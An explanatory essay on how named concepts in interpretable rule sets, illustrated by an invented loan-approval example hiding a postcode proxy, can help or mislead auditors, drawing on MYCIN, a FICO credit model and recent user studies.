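When a rule set defines a shared concept once, an auditor has fewer conditions to read and can correct a mistake in one place. But the conditions that define the concept no longer appear in the main rules, so a reader may see only a reassuring name. Recent experiments suggest that named concepts can help people notice a model's wrong answers, but that people often overlook faults in the concepts themselves.

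### A constructed loan example

The following rule set is invented for illustration. A lender approves an application if the applicant meets three conditions about residence and any two of four conditions about money: a steady job, low debts, savings and a guarantor. Four conditions make six pairs, so the flat version has six rules. One of them is

```
approve(x) ← three_years_at_address(x), on_electoral_register(x),
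             listed_postcode(x), steady_job(x), low_debts(x)
```

where a "listed" postcode is one on the lender's list of approved areas. The other five rules start with the same three conditions and end with a different pair. The structured version defines the shared conditions once:

```
approve(x) ← stable_residence(x), steady_job(x), low_debts(x)
approve(x) ← stable_residence(x), steady_job(x), savings(x)
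approve(x) ← stable_residence(x), steady_job(x), guarantor(x)
approve(x) ← stable_residence(x), low_debts(x), savings(x)
approve(x) ← stable_residence(x), low_debts(x), guarantor(x)
approve(x) ← stable_residence(x), savings(x), guarantor(x)

stable_residence(x) ← three_years_at_address(x),
                      on_electoral_register(x), listed_postcode(x)
```

| | Flat | Structured |
|---|---|---|
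| Rules, including the definition | 6 | 7 |
| Conditions in the whole rule set | 30 | 21 |
| Conditions read to check one approval | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions read to check ten approvals | 50 | 33 |
| Places to edit to remove the postcode | 6 | 1 |

To check a single approval, an auditor has to read one more condition in a structured explanation than in a flat one. From the second approval onwards, the auditor reads less with the structured explanation, if they remember the definition. Reading fewer conditions may not save time, though, since people in the alien study were slower with separate definitions.

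### Auditing a refusal

Suppose this rule set makes the lender's decisions, and the lender refuses an applicant who has a steady job, low debts and savings but no guarantor. An auditor could work through the structured version like this:

1. **Read the main rules.** Three of the six require a guarantor. The other three fail only because `stable_residence` is false, so that concept decided the case.
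2. **Open the definition.** The applicant has lived at the same address for eight years and is on the electoral register, but the postcode is not on the list.
3. **Test the condition.** The auditor changes only the postcode and runs the rules again, and the application succeeds. Past loans may then show whether people in unlisted areas really repaid less often.
4. **Correct the definition.** If the postcode has no good justification, the lender deletes it from `stable_residence`, which changes all six main rules at once.
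5. **Run old applications again.** This shows which other decisions the correction changes.

An auditor can find this fault faster in the flat version, because any of the three rules without a guarantor shows the false postcode condition on the same line as the four true ones. But correcting the flat version takes six edits, and if the lender misses one, the postcode still counts for applicants who depend on that rule. A single shared definition is easier to correct, though a mistaken edit to it affects all six rules.

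The fourth step works only because the rules make the decisions. If the rules only explained a neural network, deleting the postcode from them would not change the network. It would still refuse the same people, and the edited rules would describe it less faithfully than before.

### The postcode behind the name

If few members of an ethnic minority live in the listed areas, the postcode becomes a proxy for ethnicity, even though ethnicity does not appear in the rules.

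According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimates ethnicity from surnames and location, and credit rating agencies have no reliable demographic data on most borrowers apart from age. An auditor may therefore need such an estimate to find out whom the postcode condition excludes. But an estimate based partly on location already assumes some of the link between postcode and ethnicity that the auditor wants to test, so it would be better to ask a sample of applicants directly.

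A loan officer who reads "stable residence, steady job, low debts" has little reason to object, even if the rules behind those labels depend on the applicant's postcode. Measuring fidelity, or how closely the rules match the network's answers, would not reveal the problem either. If the network uses the postcode, the rules match its answers partly because they reproduce that dependence.

The relevance score can also stay high. Suppose an expert gives label 3 to jobs and debts, 2 to the length of residence and the electoral register, and 1 to the postcode. The first flat rule has relevance {[1,3]}. Its structured version has {[1,2], [3,3]}, which ranks higher because one good concept is enough. Removing the postcode gives {[2,2], [3,3]}, which ties with the version that includes it.

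### How a name can mislead

A condition's name can mislead an auditor about what it tests. These rules require a person to be on the electoral register to have a "stable residence", so someone who has lived in the same house for twenty years but isn't allowed to vote doesn't qualify. An auditor who relies on the name will predict the wrong decision, and may also miss that the condition excludes some people by nationality.

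A name can also cover conditions that have little in common. Length of residence and registration describe the applicant, but the postcode describes the area. Whoever names such a group will probably choose a name that fits most of its conditions, and an auditor who reads only the name will miss the one that doesn't fit. This could happen without intent to deceive, for example if a program formed the group and a language model named it.

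The third danger is that a name can make a wrong rule seem plausible. A reader who saw `listed_postcode` in the main rule would probably ask what the list is for, but "stable residence" sounds like a sensible thing for a lender to want.

### Plausible rules and correct ones

The plausibility experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues show that people's acceptance of a rule may have little to do with its accuracy. The researchers collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In the main experiments, participants compared pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities, films or poisonous mushrooms. Each pair typically had a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases.

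Participants showed no general preference for short rules. The rank correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was close to zero for traffic (0.05) and films (−0.01). For cities (0.20) and mushrooms (0.37), participants significantly preferred the longer rules.

Part of that preference may come from misunderstanding "and". In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of people thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, and the mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. People may also read "and" as adding groups together, as in "friends and colleagues", so each extra condition seems to make a rule broader. When Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions to screen out this misreading, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but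 remained for mushrooms (0.28).

People also paid little attention to how much evidence supported a rule. In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a narrower one was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The first percentage is much more reliable because it is based on more films. But when participants saw such figures, their preferences correlated with the percentage (τ = 0.24) and not with the number of films (τ = −0.08).

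For mushrooms, a rule's plausibility rose with the relevance of its most relevant property (0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of its properties (−0.11). Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that a single relevant condition may be enough to make a rule convincing. A reader of the loan rules who is impressed by "steady job" may therefore ask few questions about the other conditions.

In an earlier study they describe, many people also trusted rules more when the conditions shared a topic. A rule that linked a city's quality of living to being a European capital of culture and having many book publishers was more acceptable than one that combined the cultural title with the number of airlines founded there. Neither study tested named concepts, but a name such as "stable residence" could plausibly have the same effect because it makes its conditions appear to share a topic.

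The participants were lay people giving their impressions, so the results may not apply to experts. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, doctors rejected learned rules for being too short, which suggests that experts can also prefer longer explanations. None of these preferences shows that a rule is correct, and if a model is absurd, a faithful explanation of it should look absurd too.

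### What MYCIN's rules left out

The case for more structure goes back to MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend treatment. Its designers wrote medical knowledge as uniform if-then rules, which they expected to be easy to change and explain. William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students through a second program, GUIDON. The attempt failed, and Clancey draws lessons from the failure in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1983.

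One of Clancey's example rules has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, the rule gives some weight to three kinds of bacteria as possible causes. The conditions look alike on the page, but MYCIN works through them in order, establishing that the infection is meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial. The rule's author chose that order for a reason, but the rule doesn't record it, so MYCIN couldn't explain it.

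Elsewhere the order was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so whether it asked about alcoholism before steroids depended on how someone had numbered the rules. A student could easily mistake this order for medical strategy.

Clancey distinguishes three kinds of missing knowledge. Structural knowledge organises the subject, for example by dividing the causes of meningitis into common and unusual ones. Strategic knowledge determines what to consider first. Support knowledge justifies a rule, for example by explaining why steroids make certain bacteria more likely. Without it, people who hadn't written the rules found them hard to modify.

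MYCIN did have intermediate concepts. In one consultation, it asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the user asks why, it replies that this will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. When the user asks why again, it replies that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids. Each reply refers to another rule without explaining the medicine. Similarly, the loan rules show that the postcode matters because `stable_residence` requires it, but not why a lender should care where an applicant lives.

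Clancey's doubts had begun with a much simpler rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline and children under seven. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was so difficult to understand. Tetracycline can discolour developing teeth, but a reader can't learn this from the age limit alone. By 1993, Clancey no longer thought that a recorded reason could prove a rule correct. He thought it helped later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it.

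### A credit model with named subscales

Chen and colleagues built a real lending model much as the loan example suggests. They used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, which the credit-scoring company FICO released in 2018 for a public competition on explainable machine learning. The model predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. They divided the 23 features into ten named groups, called subscales, with one to four features each. For instance, "Trade Open Time" contains three features about how long the applicant has had credit accounts.

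The model computes a risk in three steps:

1. It gives points to each feature. For an outside agency's risk estimate, the thresholds are 64, 71, 76 and 81. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four, so the model adds 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768. It then subtracts 1.094, as it does for everyone whose estimate is on file, which leaves 1.799 points.
2. It adds up the points in each subscale and converts the total into a probability of default.
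3. It multiplies the ten probabilities by their weights, adds them up and converts the result into the final risk.

In symbols, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

```
risk from subscale k:  r_k = σ(b_k + points in subscale k)
final risk:            r   = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)
```

The numbers b and b_k are constants, and the weights α can't be negative, so a higher risk on one subscale never lowers the final risk. Many features have a similar constraint. The model classifies an applicant as high risk if the final risk is above 0.5, according to *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), which compares the model's explanations with those of two other methods.

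The subscales are real stages of the computation, unlike the concepts in a folded rule. Each subscale receives only its own features, so it can't carry hidden information from other features, which the concepts in a concept bottleneck model can do.

To explain a decision, the program selects the two subscales that contribute most and the two most important conditions in each. For one applicant with a risk of 95.2%, these subscales were Delinquency (late payments) and Trade Open Time. The two Trade Open Time conditions were an average account age of at most 48 months and one of at most 69 months. The second follows from the first, so the four conditions give the reader only three separate facts.

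The grouping did not reduce accuracy. In ten-fold cross-validation, the model classified 73.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 73.6% for a single-layer version with the same point system but no subscales. XGBoost, a widely used method, reached 73.2% with the same thresholds. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between test folds, so the methods did about equally well. Guessing would be right about half the time, because roughly half the borrowers in the data would default.

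This may not hold for other kinds of data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the first version of the work, notes that every feature in the FICO data already has a clear meaning and that most methods perform about equally well on such data.

The evidence from users is much weaker. The competition's organisers gave judges partial explanations for four cases and asked them to predict the models' answers. The judges could not use Chen and colleagues' interactive display or check whether any explanation was faithful. FICO, which has expertise in lending, then ran its own evaluation and liked the model enough to rank it first, but Chen and colleagues don't know what criteria it used. The award doesn't show that loan officers or auditors find more errors with the model.

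Chen and colleagues also left fairness to later work. They chose the subscales by hand from the feature descriptions, and they note that doing the same elsewhere requires knowledge of the subject. A subscale with a sensible name and a transparent calculation can still contain a feature that is a proxy for ethnicity.

### Do named concepts help people catch errors?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. Its first study analysed the answers of 363 people, who each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" or "reply request", and a fourth could change these concepts and see how the answer changed. The researchers arranged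 for the model to be wrong about two of the ten emails.

People without help were right 76% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw only the answer and 83% for both groups that saw concepts. The three assisted groups did not differ significantly from one another. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer (p = 0.047).

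This result is encouraging for auditors, but it only just reached statistical significance. The comparison was also with no explanation, so it doesn't show that concepts work better than a flat list of features. In a second study, 342 people classified photographs of two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts help only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively interact with the model.

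A person can look at a bird and see that the model has missed its striped chest. But in the loan rules, the computer evaluates `stable_residence` correctly every time, and the fault is in the definition. An auditor who compares the concept with the case won't find the fault unless they already have a different idea of what a stable residence is.

Two studies of image models examine faults closer to this one, and their results are less encouraging. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants did not distinguish usefully general concepts from wrong ones. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), they did not seem to care whether a concept included the background of the scene. Including the background is similar to including the neighbourhood in a residence concept.

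People also differ in how they use the chance to change concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts split their changes almost evenly between correcting errors and trying out adjustments, and made fewer changes over time. Lay people made more changes with an inaccurate model than with an accurate one. The paper warns that probing a model this way may not be practical, or even occur to every user.

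A wrong explanation can be worse than none. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. In one experiment, people also did worse when they later worked alone. According to the paper, these effects may reflect changes in trust rather than understanding.

For this reason, a study should count convincing mistakes separately. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for 32 people who looked for product defects. It classes an explanation as misleading if the person found it helpful but misjudged the model's prediction. The concept-based program had the lowest share of misleading explanations, at 3.1%. An audit of the loan rules could likewise record how often people call an explanation helpful while approving a decision that depends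 on the postcode.

Concepts can also help a program search for errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for groups of cases that a model gets wrong in the same way, and uses the model's own concept predictions to explain what the cases have in common. For one group of errors on pictures of women, a rival method suggested the keyword "man". A team that trusted that label might try to fix the wrong thing. The comparison assessed the quality of the labels but did not test whether people found more faults by using them.

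### Checks that don't rely on the name

Since people tend to accept overbroad concepts, an auditor needs checks that work even when a concept's name sounds right. The easiest is a list of every original feature the rule set uses, which a program can produce by unfolding all the definitions and removing duplicates. The loan rules have 30 conditions in flat form but only seven different features, so the postcode is easy to spot in the list. The display can also automatically open any definition that contains a feature known to be sensitive, such as a postcode or surname, though this won't catch a proxy that nobody has thought of.

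To find unknown proxies, the auditor can drop one condition at a time from a concept, rerun past applications, and record whose decisions change and whether the rules still predict repayment. If dropping the postcode condition barely affects the predictions but gets many applicants from one ethnic group approved, the lender has little reason to keep it. The auditor should test the electoral register condition in the same way.

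Someone who didn't choose the name should check it. One person could read the three conditions without the name and suggest a name for them. Another could read only the name "stable residence" and decide which of several applicants have one. The most informative applicants are those who meet only some of the conditions, such as someone who has spent twenty years at a registered address in an unlisted area. If people think this applicant has a stable residence but the applicant doesn't have one under the rules, the name is wrong.

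Splitting the concept instead of renaming it may solve the problem. If the first two conditions became `settled_applicant` and the third became `listed_area`, all six main rules would show that the area counts. The whole rule set would grow from 21 conditions to 27, including the one that defines `listed_area`, or to 26 if the main rules used `listed_postcode` directly.

Finally, the lender can record the reason for each condition next to the definition, as Clancey's criticism suggests. An auditor can check a reason such as "losses are higher in unlisted areas" against past loans. The record should also include who chose the condition and the name. Meske and colleagues ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation guides an important decision, and with this record the auditor would at least know whom to ask.
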